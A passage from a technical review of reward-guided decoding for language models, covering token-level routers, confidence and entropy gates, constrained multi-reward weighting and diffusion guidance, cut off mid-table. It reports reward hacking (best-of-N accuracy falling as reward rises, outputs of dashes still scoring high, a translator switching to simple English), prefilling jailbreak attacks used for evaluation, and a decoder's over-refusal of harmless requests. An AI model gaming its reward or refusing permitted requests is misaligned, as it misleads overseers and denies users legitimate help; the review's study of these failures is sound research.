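| C | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.355 | 0.183 |

Averaging probabilities favours A and C, each of which has a high probability under one model. Averaging logits multiplies the probabilities (and takes the square root of the product when α = 0.5), so it favours B, which is plausible under both models. At moderate α, averaging logits is the safer way to keep the reward model from dominating, because a token that is nearly impossible under the base model stays unlikely, whereas averaging probabilities can give it a probability of almost α.

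The logit version is also probably the more accurate description of the system, because the rest of the paper describes the router as blending logits. In this version, α gives the same balance between the two models as the guidance strength used so far when w = α/(1 − α), so α = 0.5 corresponds to w = 1 and α = 0.9 to w = 9. When the router outputs values near 1, the reward model therefore largely determines which token is chosen.

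### How the router learns its weights

The router is a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and a sigmoid output that keeps α between 0 and 1. For the Llama models, it takes all the logits from both models as input, which requires about 33 million parameters. For the Qwen models, Rai and colleagues give it only the 1,000 highest logits from each model. This shorter list doesn't show which token each logit belongs to, so they attach a learned vector that identifies each token.

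Training leaves both large models frozen and uses 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, one of step-by-step maths solutions and one of general instructions. For each token the loss is

−log π_guided(correct next token) + λ × H(α)

where the correct next token comes from the reference text and

H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α)

Training the router doesn't require labels for α. Let d be a token's logit in the reward model minus its logit in the base model. Under the logit formula, the first term of the loss pushes α up when d for the correct token exceeds the average d under the current mixture, and down otherwise. In effect, the router learns to detect when the reward model predicts the reference text better than the base model does.

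The second term, an entropy penalty, is largest at α = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it discourages equal mixtures. With λ = 0.5, the value in the Qwen system, moving α from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the penalty by 0.18. This improves the router's training objective even if the correct token becomes up to 17% less likely, so training can favor relying on one model without good evidence for it.

### Gains on maths, losses elsewhere

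Rai and colleagues trained the reward models on pairs of next steps, one valid and one wrong, that continued the same correct beginning of a maths solution. They tested on MATH500, the medical questions of MedXpertQA, and AlpacaEval, which reports a length-adjusted win rate. GenARM used the same reward models with α = 0.5.

| System | MATH500 | MedXpertQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | 32.0 | 13.0 | 17.3 |
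| Reward model alone (8B) | 47.2 | 11.6 | 2.8 |
| GenARM | 49.2 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| TARo | 54.4 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, base model | 60.8 | 11.8 | 33.6 |
| Reward model alone (0.5B) | 24.2 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| GenARM | 56.4 | 9.8 | 18.9 |
| TARo | 64.8 | 9.8 | 21.6 |

With Llama, the router kept the benefit of guidance on maths and removed its harm on general instructions, as an adaptive weight should. With Qwen, the router still reduced performance on two of the three tasks. AlpacaEval fell by 12 points, even though the router's training data included general instructions. At α = 0 the output is the base model's own, so the router could have avoided these losses by setting α to 0 where guidance was harmful.

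Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Two independent runs on 500 problems can easily differ by six points, so the 4-point gain over the Qwen base model and the 5-point gain over GenARM with Llama are both uncertain. The medical scores are even harder to interpret. The sample questions in the prompt have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, and every system in the table is close to that.

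The 22-point gain over the Llama base model is far too large to be chance, but the reward model was much better at math than the base model. The starting score of 32.0% is also low, since Park and colleagues, in their work on process reward models, got 46.6% from single samples of a Llama-3.1-8B model on the same problems. A different prompt or way of extracting answers could explain part of the gap between these two scores, and guidance may have fixed some formatting errors as well as reasoning errors.

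### What the router depends on

With Qwen, the gain on maths depended on combining the entropy penalty with the top 1,000 logits, which scored 64.8% on MATH500. Without the penalty, the router scored 60.2% with the top 100 or 1,000 logits and 61.8% with the top 10,000. With the penalty but only 100 logits, it scored 59.8%. Three of these four other variants were slightly worse than the base model. Rai and colleagues compared the variants on the test benchmarks, so the best score probably overstates the method's benefit. With Llama, the combination that worked best for Qwen scored 50.6% on maths, against 54.4% for the full list of logits without the penalty.

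They also tried other inputs with Llama:

| Router input | MATH500 | MedXpertQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states of both models | 49.6 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Internal state of the reward model | 51.2 | 12.6 | 15.7 |
| Logits of the reward model | 52.6 | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Logits of both models | 54.4 | 13.2 | 20.8 |

The reward model's logits alone gave most of the benefit. A router that uses logits rather than internal states also works with a larger model of the same family, because the two models share a vocabulary. The routers and their reward models guided Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B without retraining. Both guided models did better than the base model and GenARM in maths, with smaller improvements on the medical questions.

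Rai and colleagues tested whether the weight has to change at every token by training a prompt-level router, which picks one α for the whole response. It scored 33.2% on MATH500, compared with 49.6% for a token-level router with the same inputs, and they concluded that token-level control is essential for structured reasoning. But GenARM scored 49.2% with a constant α of 0.5. The prompt-level router could have output that constant every time, so its low score reflects a failure of training. Comparing the token-level router with GenARM is fairer, and shows no benefit from token-level weights with those inputs. The prompt-level router also scored 22.1 on AlpacaEval, higher than any token-level version.

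On MATH500 with Qwen, the learned weights gave the reward model the most influence over tokens that organise an argument and the least over tokens that come from the wording of the problem. The tokens with the highest average α included "Step", "cases", "Evaluate" and "determine", while those with the lowest included "students", "profit" and "bag".

The router slows generation when it reads every logit. With Llama, it cut the speed from 81 to 33 tokens per second, although answers were short enough that the system completed 14% more queries in the same time. With Qwen, when the router read 1,000 logits, the system generated tokens as fast as GenARM but completed 31% fewer queries.

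### Weighting by confidence

A router needs reference text and training. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, propose a formula that needs neither. Their method, BlendIn, uses a small instruction-tuned language model as a guide, rather than a reward model, but the problem of how far to trust it is the same. The decoder consults the guide only when the base model's most probable token has a probability below 0.4. It then averages the two sets of probabilities with a weight on the guide of

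α = p_g / (p_b + p_g) + 0.1 × q

capped at 1. Here p_b and p_g are the highest probabilities in the base model's and the guide's distributions, and q is the base model's probability for the guide's favourite token. The decoder picks the token with the highest average.

Suppose the base model gives token A a probability of 0.30 and token B 0.10, while the guide gives them 0.05 and 0.75. The guide's weight is then α = 0.75/1.05 + 0.01 ≈ 0.72, so B scores 0.57 and A scores 0.12. If the guide had given B only 0.20, α would be 0.41, and A would score 0.20 and B 0.14. A model's confidence raises both its weight and the probability that the weight multiplies. Ignoring the smaller terms, each model's top token therefore gets a score proportional to the square of the probability that model gives it, so the rule usually picks the more confident model's top token.

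The baseline was Nudging, an earlier method that uses the guide's token whenever the base model is unsure. On samples of 100 questions, BlendIn scored higher than Nudging in several cases. The largest relative gain was 50%, from 0.10 to 0.15 on XSTest, a set of prompts about safety and needless refusal. On the full test set, the same pair of models scored 0.90 with either method. Across nine full tests, BlendIn gained 0.01 or 0.02 in three, all within the margin of error, and nothing in the other six.

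A second experiment on full test sets casts doubt on the formula itself. With a Qwen guide and a Llama base model, the automatic weight scored 0.12 on school maths problems, while a constant weight of 0.5 scored 0.28. But the 0.12 conflicts with the main results, where the automatic weight scored 0.29 with the same models and threshold. Gan and colleagues recommend tuning α for each task.

### Opening a gate on low reward or low confidence

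*Latent Reward Steering* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns steering on or off instead of giving it a graded weight. The method changes the base model's internal state rather than its token probabilities. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express internal states as a short list of features, reduces the state at one layer to ten numbers. A small reward model uses these numbers to estimate whether the reasoning will end in a correct answer. To steer, the method adjusts the ten numbers in the direction that raises this estimate fastest, converts the adjustment into a change in the internal state and applies it.

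The gate opens in either of two cases:

- the estimated reward is below a threshold, or
- the base model's highest probability at the previous token was below another threshold.

The effect of the gate is clear from a comparison with steering at every token. The base model here is Open-Reasoner-7B.

| Benchmark | No steering | Every token | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
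| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 32.3 | 30.8 | 39.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| IneqMath (inequalities) | 46.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |

With a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model, steering at every token lowered accuracy on five of the six benchmarks, while gated steering raised it on all six. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain there means three more correct answers. But the gate probably does help, because the results are consistent across benchmarks. It's unclear from the table which of the two conditions produced the benefit.

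The gate is poor at detecting which answers need help. The base model was wrong in 64.8% of 398 matched pairs. Steering corrected 27% of its wrong answers (17.3% of all pairs) but made 22% of its right answers wrong (7.8% of all pairs), so much of the net gain came from the base model being wrong more often than right. The gate opened for 27.9% of tokens. It opened an average of 924 times in problems that ended in a wrong answer and 526 times in those that ended in a right one, although some of that difference may arise because harder problems have longer solutions.

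Another weakness of the reward condition is that the reward model whose low score triggers a correction also determines that correction. If the model underrates a sound but unusual line of reasoning, its influence increases when its score is wrong. Li and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated reward model could amplify bad reasoning. They also trained their reward model on whole sequences of internal states but apply it to one state at a time to save computation.

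### Intervening where entropy is high

The top token's probability is a crude measure of uncertainty because it doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4. The model is much less certain if 60 other tokens have 0.01 each than if two others have 0.35 and 0.25. Entropy, the average of −log p over the possible next tokens, reflects this difference. It is 3.1 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

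Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, use entropy to decide where the reward model may act. Their method, GGRO, works as follows:

1. The base model writes normally until the entropy of its next token exceeds a threshold.
2. The decoder computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the token at that position, which estimates how the reward would change with each possible replacement.
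3. It inserts the token with the most favourable estimate, and the base model continues to the next point of high entropy.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a few times on the same segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

GGRO's strongest results were on safety. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Against Llama-3.1-8B, these attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time without guidance, 43.1% with ARGS, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with GGRO. On the difficult general questions of MMLU-Pro, GGRO raised accuracy from 44.1% to 54.0%, compared with 52.5% for best-of-64. But it also refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, GGRO reduced the attack success rate only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

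On 100 harmful prompts, raising the entropy threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 cut the share of inserted tokens from 16.2% to 9.7% and barely changed the attack success rate, which went from 25% to 26%. At a threshold of 2.0, the share of inserted tokens fell to 6.3% and attack success rose to 38%. Using the highest probability instead of entropy as the trigger raised attack success from 26% to 32% and lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 54.0% to 52.4%. Without knowing how often each trigger fired, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from choosing better positions.

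Lin and Zhang also gave both GGRO and best-of-N more computing time on MMLU-Pro questions. Best-of-N's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. GGRO's accuracy kept increasing and its reward levelled off. But GGRO compared at most eight versions of each segment, while best-of-N compared up to 48 whole responses, so GGRO may not have searched enough to reach the same decline. GGRO's formula for the inserted token leaves out the base model's probability, so nothing limits how unlikely that token may be.

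### Whether the base model's doubt says anything about the reward

The base model's confidence measures how much probability it puts on one token. The distribution may be flat because several continuations are equally good, in which case the reward hardly matters. It may also be flat because the base model does not distinguish good continuations from bad ones, and then the reward matters a great deal but may be hard to estimate accurately.

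An uncertainty gate can work without any information about the reward model's accuracy. Suppose the reward model picks the better of two tokens 70% of the time whether or not the base model is confident, while the base model picks it 95% of the time when confident and 50% when unsure. Following the reward model only at unsure steps is then more accurate than following either model throughout. But if the unsure steps are hard for both models and the reward model is right only 45% of the time there, the gate is less accurate than the base model alone.

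Gan and colleagues found some evidence for this second possibility. Across pairs of models using Nudging, a higher rate of intervention was associated with worse results on three of six benchmarks, and they suggest that the guide may struggle at the same positions as the base model. They also note that a bad suggestion can confuse the base model and so cause further interventions, which could also explain the correlation. Checking the guide's confidence did not solve the problem. When they accepted the guide's token only if the guide was more confident than the base model and the token was already among the base model's top candidates, accuracy with a Llama guide and a Llama base model fell to 0.45 on the school maths problems, compared with 0.58 for BlendIn.

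A gate based on the base model's uncertainty also misses confident mistakes. In the earlier example, the base model gave a harmful opening a probability of 0.98. Its entropy there would be far below 1.5 and its highest probability far above 0.4, so neither GGRO nor BlendIn would intervene. Where the base model is uncertain, even a fixed weight gives the reward a lot of influence. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15, and the less likely one has a reward 0.8 higher, a weight of 0.36 is enough to reverse the choice. These gates therefore mainly keep the reward from overriding the base model where it is confident.

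TARo's router, by contrast, is trained by comparing the two models' predictions with a reference. This gives it evidence about when the reward model is the better guide, at least on text like its training data. The router kept most of its benefit on maths when it received only the reward model's logits, which suggests that most of the useful signal comes from the reward model. A direct test would take candidate tokens at many positions, finish the text several times from each, and check how often the token with the higher reward led to the better result. If that rate is no higher where the base model is unsure, entropy can show where the base model needs help but not whether the reward model can provide it.

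## Setting the weights when several rewards are combined

A decoder often has to combine several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, which compete with each other as well as with the base model. If the decoder adds the scores with equal weights, the reward whose scores vary most among the candidates determines most of the choices.

Suppose two independent, normally distributed rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of √26, about 5.1. Choosing the response with the highest sum out of 100 raises the second reward by an average of 2.5 of its standard deviations and the first by only 0.5. Each gain is proportional to the reward's correlation with the sum, which is 0.98 for the second reward and 0.20 for the first.

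In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive the same correlation for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt. They trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, of which readability varied more. In one example, the trained Llama-3.2-3B wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. Its win rate against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, was 35.6%. Dividing each score by its standard deviation across the responses to a prompt before adding the scores raised the win rate to 68.8%.

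These are training results, but the arithmetic is the same for a decoder that selects by summed rewards. Equal spreads don't guarantee that the weights will have their intended effect, though. *GDPO* (2026) reports that a model in training may keep improving the easier reward even when the developer gives the harder one a larger weight.

### A fixed weight and its trade-off curve

*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* measures what a fixed weight does in image captioning. One reward model penalises hallucinations, meaning objects that are not in the image. The other rewards recall, the share of the objects found by a detector that the caption mentions. To make them easier to combine, the training of the first pushes its scores towards 1 for good captions and 0 for bad ones, and recall already runs from 0 to 1. At each step the base model writes 30 candidate sentences, and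 the decoder keeps the one with the highest

w × hallucination reward + (1 − w) × recall reward

The table gives results for the base model LLaVA-1.5-7B on the COCO and AMBER benchmarks. Hallucination is the percentage of mentioned objects that are not in the image.

| Weight w | COCO hallucination | COCO recall | AMBER hallucination | AMBER recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15.1 | 81.3 | 7.6 | 49.3 |
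| 1 | 4.5 | 76.0 | 3.4 | 52.4 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 76.8 | 3.2 | 56.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 78.6 | 4.4 | 60.8 |
| 0.25 | 7.7 | 81.6 | 6.5 | 63.8 |
| 0 | 24.2 | 85.2 | 14.8 | 64.3 |

The trade-off between recall and hallucination is strongly nonlinear. On COCO, lowering w from 1 to 0.5 raises recall by 2.6 points and the hallucination rate by 0.8 points, while lowering it from 0.25 to 0 raises recall by 3.7 points and triples the hallucination rate. At w = 0 nothing penalises invented objects, so the decoder favours captions that name as many objects as possible.

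The weight that reduces hallucination the most without losing recall is about 0.25 on COCO and 1 on AMBER. The paper attributes this difference to the number of objects the detector finds, which averages 21.4 per image on COCO and 9.9 on AMBER and makes recall scores lower on COCO. One more correct object raises recall by about 0.05 in a typical COCO image and 0.10 in a typical AMBER image, so the same weight gives recall about half as much influence on COCO. If scores were lower by the same amount for every candidate, the choice between them wouldn't change. Two rewards with the same range can therefore have different spreads, and a developer can find the right weight only by measuring hallucination and recall at different weights on each kind of image.

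### Turning a limit into a weight

For safety, a developer may find it easier to state a limit than a weight. LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), by Chittepu and colleagues, starts from a limit τ on the average score of a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The aim is to maximise

F(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π‖π₀)

among all distributions π whose average cost is at most τ.

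A Lagrange multiplier λ replaces the limit on average cost with a penalty, so the decoder maximises F(π) − λ × (average cost). If λ is zero, harm is not penalised. As λ rises, the average cost of the best distribution falls, and at some value of λ it is exactly τ.

The distribution found at that price, π_λ, also solves the original problem. Take any other distribution π whose average cost c is within the limit. Because π_λ is the best at price λ,

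F(π) − λc ≤ F(π_λ) − λτ

and therefore F(π) ≤ F(π_λ) − λ(τ − c). The last term can only lower the right-hand side, since neither λ nor τ − c is negative, so no distribution within the limit beats π_λ. If the average cost is already below τ at λ = 0, the limit has no effect and the price stays at zero.

For a given λ, the solution is the reward-tilted distribution with the net reward r − λc in place of r. LARA estimates λ as follows:

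1. Draw responses from the base model, 20 for each of 2,000 prompts, and score each one for reward and cost.
2. For a trial λ, weight each response to a prompt by exp((r − λc)/β) and compute the weighted average cost over all prompts.
3. If this average is above τ, raise λ; if it is below, lower λ.
4. Repeat by binary search, halving the interval each time, until the average equals τ.

Binary search works because the average cost never rises with λ. Its slope is minus the average variance of the cost within each prompt, divided by β. Chittepu and colleagues then repeat the estimate of λ on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and use the 97.5th percentile, a deliberately high value, in case the prompts differ from those in deployment. This takes about two minutes. Best-of-N or the token rule then runs unchanged, with r − λc as its reward.

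Estimating λ removes one problem of scale. Multiplying every cost and the limit by ten reduces the estimated λ to a tenth of its value and leaves every choice the same.

### Two responses and a tighter limit

Suppose the base model has two equally likely answers to a prompt. Answer A is detailed but risky, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Answer B is cautious, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With β = 1, the tilt makes A exp(1 − 2λ) times as likely as B.

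| Limit on average cost | λ | Probability of A | Net reward of A | Net reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| −0.4 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 1.92 |

A has the higher net reward under the looser limit, and B has the higher net reward under the tighter one. Their ranking switches at λ = 0.5, which corresponds to a limit of 0.

The example also shows a gap between the theory and best-of-N. The tilted distribution meets the limit of 0.2 by returning A 60% of the time. Best-of-20 with the same λ returns A almost every time, because A nearly always appears among the 20 and has the higher net reward, so the average cost is close to 1. Chittepu and colleagues describe the multiplier as exact for methods that select whole responses, such as best-of-N, but their proof is about the tilted distribution. Soft best-of-N approaches that distribution,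 but ordinary best-of-N is not guaranteed to. The gap may be small over thousands of prompts, since different prompts switch answers at different values of λ, but this would have to be measured.

### Costs, limits and judges

They measured this with best-of-20 decoding on Llama-3.2-3B, which they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The reward and cost models were trained on the helpfulness and harmfulness labels of BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

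| Limit τ | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none exists | |

Best-of-20 met every cost limit that the base model could meet, but the cost weight λ rose steeply near the strictest of these limits. At λ = 17.37, the reward hardly affects the choice, and the decoder picks nearly the lowest-cost response of the 20. A limit that is too strict therefore recreates the original problem, with the cost model as the dominant score.

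The main comparison used limits of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, which gave λ = 0.6 and λ = 2, respectively. LARA's baselines were no safety penalty, a larger penalty, and two fine-tuned models, Safe-RLHF (trained under the same kind of limit) and SafeDPO. Separate 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models scored the Llama systems' answers to 1,024 test prompts. Safe-RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness overall. Best-of-20 with the estimated λ had the best balance among the decoding methods, and was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Answers were highly harmful without the penalty, while raising λ to 2 reduced helpfulness and added little safety. The token-level decoders were all less helpful than the unguided model.

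GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-20 answers, by contrast, barely changed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues point out that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models, so a gain on one and a loss on the other could cancel out. That explanation is plausible, but the ratings would also stay flat if λ mainly changed features that affect cost models' scores and not other judges' ratings.

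### What the guarantee takes for granted

A theorem bounds the error in the estimated λ. It assumes that the reward and cost models are fixed and have bounded scores, that the calibration prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that costs vary enough among the responses to determine λ. Even then, with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1 and λ searched between 0 and 1, the bound is too loose to be informative unless there are more than nine million responses per prompt. The measured costs therefore support the use of 20 responses much better than the theorem does.

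The theorem holds whether or not the cost model is accurate, so it doesn't guarantee anything about real harm. If the cost model misses a kind of harm, the decoder can meet the limit while producing it. The limit also applies to the average cost, so individual answers can exceed it. If 99% of answers have a cost of −4.2 and 1% have a cost of 15.8, the average is −4.0, which satisfies the limit used for Llama.

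Choosing the limit is also hard. The overall level of a cost model's scores is as arbitrary as a reward model's, so a limit of −4 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harm. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) gives a threshold some meaning by using GPT-4 to judge responses across the score range of a harmlessness reward model. Scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses scoring −12 or more to be harmless.

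### Recomputing the weights during decoding

That paper's method, SITAlign, maximises one reward subject to thresholds on the others, and computes new multipliers at every token. Finding them exactly would take too long, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation around zero, which should be most accurate when the thresholds hardly bind. In a test on safety prompts, SITAlign met its harmlessness threshold, and its win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, a decoder with fixed weights. But MOD scored higher on harmlessness, so the two methods were at different points of the trade-off, and a different fixed weight for MOD might have closed much of the helpfulness gap.

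*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder that recomputes the weights for each block of text to favour whichever reward is doing worst, without using a threshold. It then picks the candidate block with the highest weighted score. The method needs a trained value function for each reward to predict the final score from unfinished text. The rewards also need comparable scales, because otherwise the decoder may favour a reward only because its scores are on a lower scale.

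### Multiplying distributions

Another approach treats every score as a probability distribution. A logarithmic opinion pool combines the forecasts of several experts by raising each one's probabilities to a weight and multiplying the results, which is the same as taking a weighted sum of log-probabilities. The weights usually add up to 1 and none is negative. Wang and colleagues, who extended HedgeTune to several scores, drop both conditions and call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP:

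π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α × p₂(y)^(w₂) × … × p_m(y)^(w_m)

Each p is either another language model's probability for the response or, for a reward model, exp(r). With one reward model, this is the reward-tilted distribution with the base model's probability raised to an adjustable power α.

The exponent α acts as an inverse temperature. At α = 0 the base model's probabilities have no influence, and as α grows the pool gives more weight to the base model's most likely responses. In the two-token example, the base model makes A 12 times as likely as B. Setting α = 2 raises that ratio to 144, so B overtakes A at w ≈ 6.2 instead of 3.1. Only the ratio w/α matters if the decoder always takes the top choice. When the decoder samples, doubling both w and α concentrates probability on the top choice without changing the ranking.

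To apply the pool, the decoder runs soft best-of-N at a guidance strength of 1, with the reward replaced by

(α − 1) × log π₀(y) + w₂ × log p₂(y) + … + w_m × log p_m(y)

The base model's exponent falls by 1 because sampling from the base model already weights responses by their probability once. Wang and colleagues also test hard selection, which takes the response with the highest score.

Gradient ascent sets the weights over 500 steps, using 200 questions with known answers. Each weight starts at 1 and grows while its score helps separate right answers from wrong ones. A weight can become negative.

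### Accuracy with faulty rewards and with several models

The first test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 63.4% correctly when sampling and 66.1% when choosing its most likely answer. Wang and colleagues paired it with an artificial reward that favoured a wrong answer at a rate they controlled. Following the reward alone gave very poor accuracy when the reward was often wrong. The fitted pool generally did better than either the model or the reward alone.

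When the reward was accurate, the fitted α was close to zero, so the safeguard did little harm. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, which is roughly chance on these questions, its fitted weight became negative, and accuracy rose again because a reward that is usually wrong helps to rule answers out. When weights had to be non-negative, accuracy fell back to that of the base model. The conditions were favourable, though, because the reward had the same error rate on the tuning questions as on the 4,041 test questions. A negative weight would be dangerous if the reward became more accurate in use.

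The second test pooled four small language models on GSM8K's school maths problems. One model wrote up to 200 solutions, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. Averaging prevents a bias against long solutions, but the selection rule then no longer exactly matches the product formula. The table gives accuracy on 1,119 problems, averaged over different numbers of samples. The best-of-N column shows the best result from scoring with either one model or the plain sum.

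| Base model | One sample | Best-of-N | Equal weights | SLOP, sampling | SLOP, hard selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 71.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights for the three weaker base models. Hard selection scored 1.4 to 3.4 points higher than best-of-N for those models and 0.2 points lower for Phi-3.5-mini, so robustness hardly reduced performance here.

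Much of the improvement came from using a strong model to choose among a weak model's answers. When Gemma wrote the solutions, the fitted weight was 33.9 for Phi, 10.2 for Qwen3, 2.6 for Qwen2 and about zero for Gemma itself. A single sample from Phi was right 81.5% of the time, more often than any pool of solutions written by another model, so a developer who has Phi available would do better to generate answers with it.

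### A limit or a set of labels

LARA needs a trained cost model and a limit on its average score, but the 2,000 calibration prompts need no labels. SLOP needs no limit, but it needs a true score for every candidate, which is easy to get for maths problems and hard to get for safety. SLOP can use these true scores to detect a useless reward and reduce its weight. LARA has no such check, so if a cost model's scores were pure noise, LARA would still raise λ until the average score met the limit.

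SLOP's weakness is that it maximises a single true reward without keeping any other quality above a minimum. In the robot-arm tests described earlier, the same fitting procedure set the safety weight to zero for one kind of simulator error, and violations rose. Where such a minimum matters, a developer with reliable labels could use them to check that the cost model tracks real harm, then set the weight from a limit on the cost.

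### When two rewards share an error

Suppose a confident but dangerous piece of medical advice gets a helpfulness reward that is 1 too high and a cost that is 1 too low. Its net reward under LARA is then too high by 1 + λ, which is 1.6 at λ = 0.6 and 2.7 at λ = 1.66. Tightening the limit raises λ and so strengthens the preference for the dangerous answer. If the reward and cost are both too high for long answers, the errors partly cancel.

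Wang and colleagues analyse shared errors in a simplified case with two possible answers. Each of m models gives the right answer a score advantage that is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and η is the correlation between any two models' advantages. With the best weights and hard selection, the accuracy is

Φ( √( m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2, one model is right 69% of the time. Sixteen models with independent errors reach 98%, but sixteen with a correlation of 0.5 reach only 75%, and no number of further models can take them past 76%. The same ceiling applies to ensembles of reward models trained for a single purpose.

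Fitting the weights on labelled answers can reduce the influence of reward models that tend to err together. Wang and colleagues also computed the weights directly from the means and correlations of the scores. This came close to the fitted weights for three of the base models, but for Gemma the scores were so strongly correlated that the calculation became unstable, and accuracy was 43.4%, no better than a single sample. No set of positive weights will select the right answer if every score favours the same wrong one.

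## Reward guidance in diffusion language models

A left-to-right decoder, even one with token-level weights, can steer only the next token. A diffusion language model drafts every position of a response at once and refines the draft over many steps. Its decoder can therefore score a complete rough draft at each step and use the gradient of that score to adjust all the unfinished positions together.

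Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *TESS 2*, did this with a diffusion model adapted from Mistral-7B. Its draft holds one number per vocabulary token at every position and starts as pure noise. Each of about 100 steps works as follows:

1. The base model predicts logits for every position from the noisy draft.
2. The decoder turns the logits into probabilities and uses them to average the reward model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network.
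3. The reward model scores the averaged embeddings, and backpropagation gives the gradient of the score with respect to each logit.
4. The decoder multiplies the gradient by a guidance weight and adds it to the logits.
5. It adds noise again, slightly less than before, to form the next draft.

Without guidance, the model scored 63.1 on AlpacaEval. A guidance weight of 0.25 added 3 points, and somewhat higher weights gave a small gain. Much higher weights produced text made mostly of dashes, which still earned a high reward.

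Gradient guidance can collapse this way more easily than best-of-N can, because repeated gradient steps can raise the logit of any token, even one the base model gives almost no probability.

### Averaged embeddings and real tokens

The reward model was trained only on real tokens, so its score may be unreliable for an input like the average of the embeddings for "rise" and "fall", which corresponds to no word. An earlier method, APS, avoids this by sampling a token at each position and scoring the sampled text. It then applies the gradient as if the input had been the averaged embeddings, so the gradient comes from a different point than the one the decoder adjusts.

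*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* introduces EntRGi, which mixes the two kinds of input. It works with masked diffusion models, whose drafts begin as a row of mask tokens. At each step, the base model predicts a distribution for every masked position, and the decoder fills in the position with the lowest entropy and keeps that token from then on. For each masked position, the reward model's input is

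(1 − h) × averaged embedding + h × sampled token's embedding, with h = entropy / log K

where K is the vocabulary size, so log K is the largest possible entropy. A confident prediction gives an input close to the average, and an uncertain one gives an input closer to a real token. The gradient reaches the logits only through the averaged embedding.

In the main experiments, the decoder samples, mixes, scores and updates three times before it fills in a token. The base model then computes new distributions, which replace the adjusted logits at the positions still masked. The entropy determines only the form of the reward model's input, not the guidance strength.

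The paper argues that EntRGi improves on APS at every entropy level, but this depends on the reward model staying reliable near real tokens. If g is the distance between the averaged and the sampled embedding, the mixed input lies h × g from the average and (1 − h) × g from the sampled token. These distances always add up to g, so mixing reduces one error only by increasing the other.

Suppose several tokens are equally likely and their embeddings are perpendicular vectors of length 1. With log K at about 11, the figure the paper gives, the distances are:

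| Equally likely tokens | h | Distance from the average | Distance from the nearest real token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

When two tokens are equally likely, their average still makes up 94% of the input, although that average is far from any word. EntRGi is therefore closer to plain averaging than to APS over most of the range.

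### Results on 7B and 8B models

The main tests used Dream, a 7-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, and a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. Each method generated four responses to each of 320 prompts per benchmark, at a sampling temperature of 0.7. The table shows the highest reward among the four, then the rating from LMUnit, a separate 72-billion-parameter judge with a scale from 1 to 5.

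| Method | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
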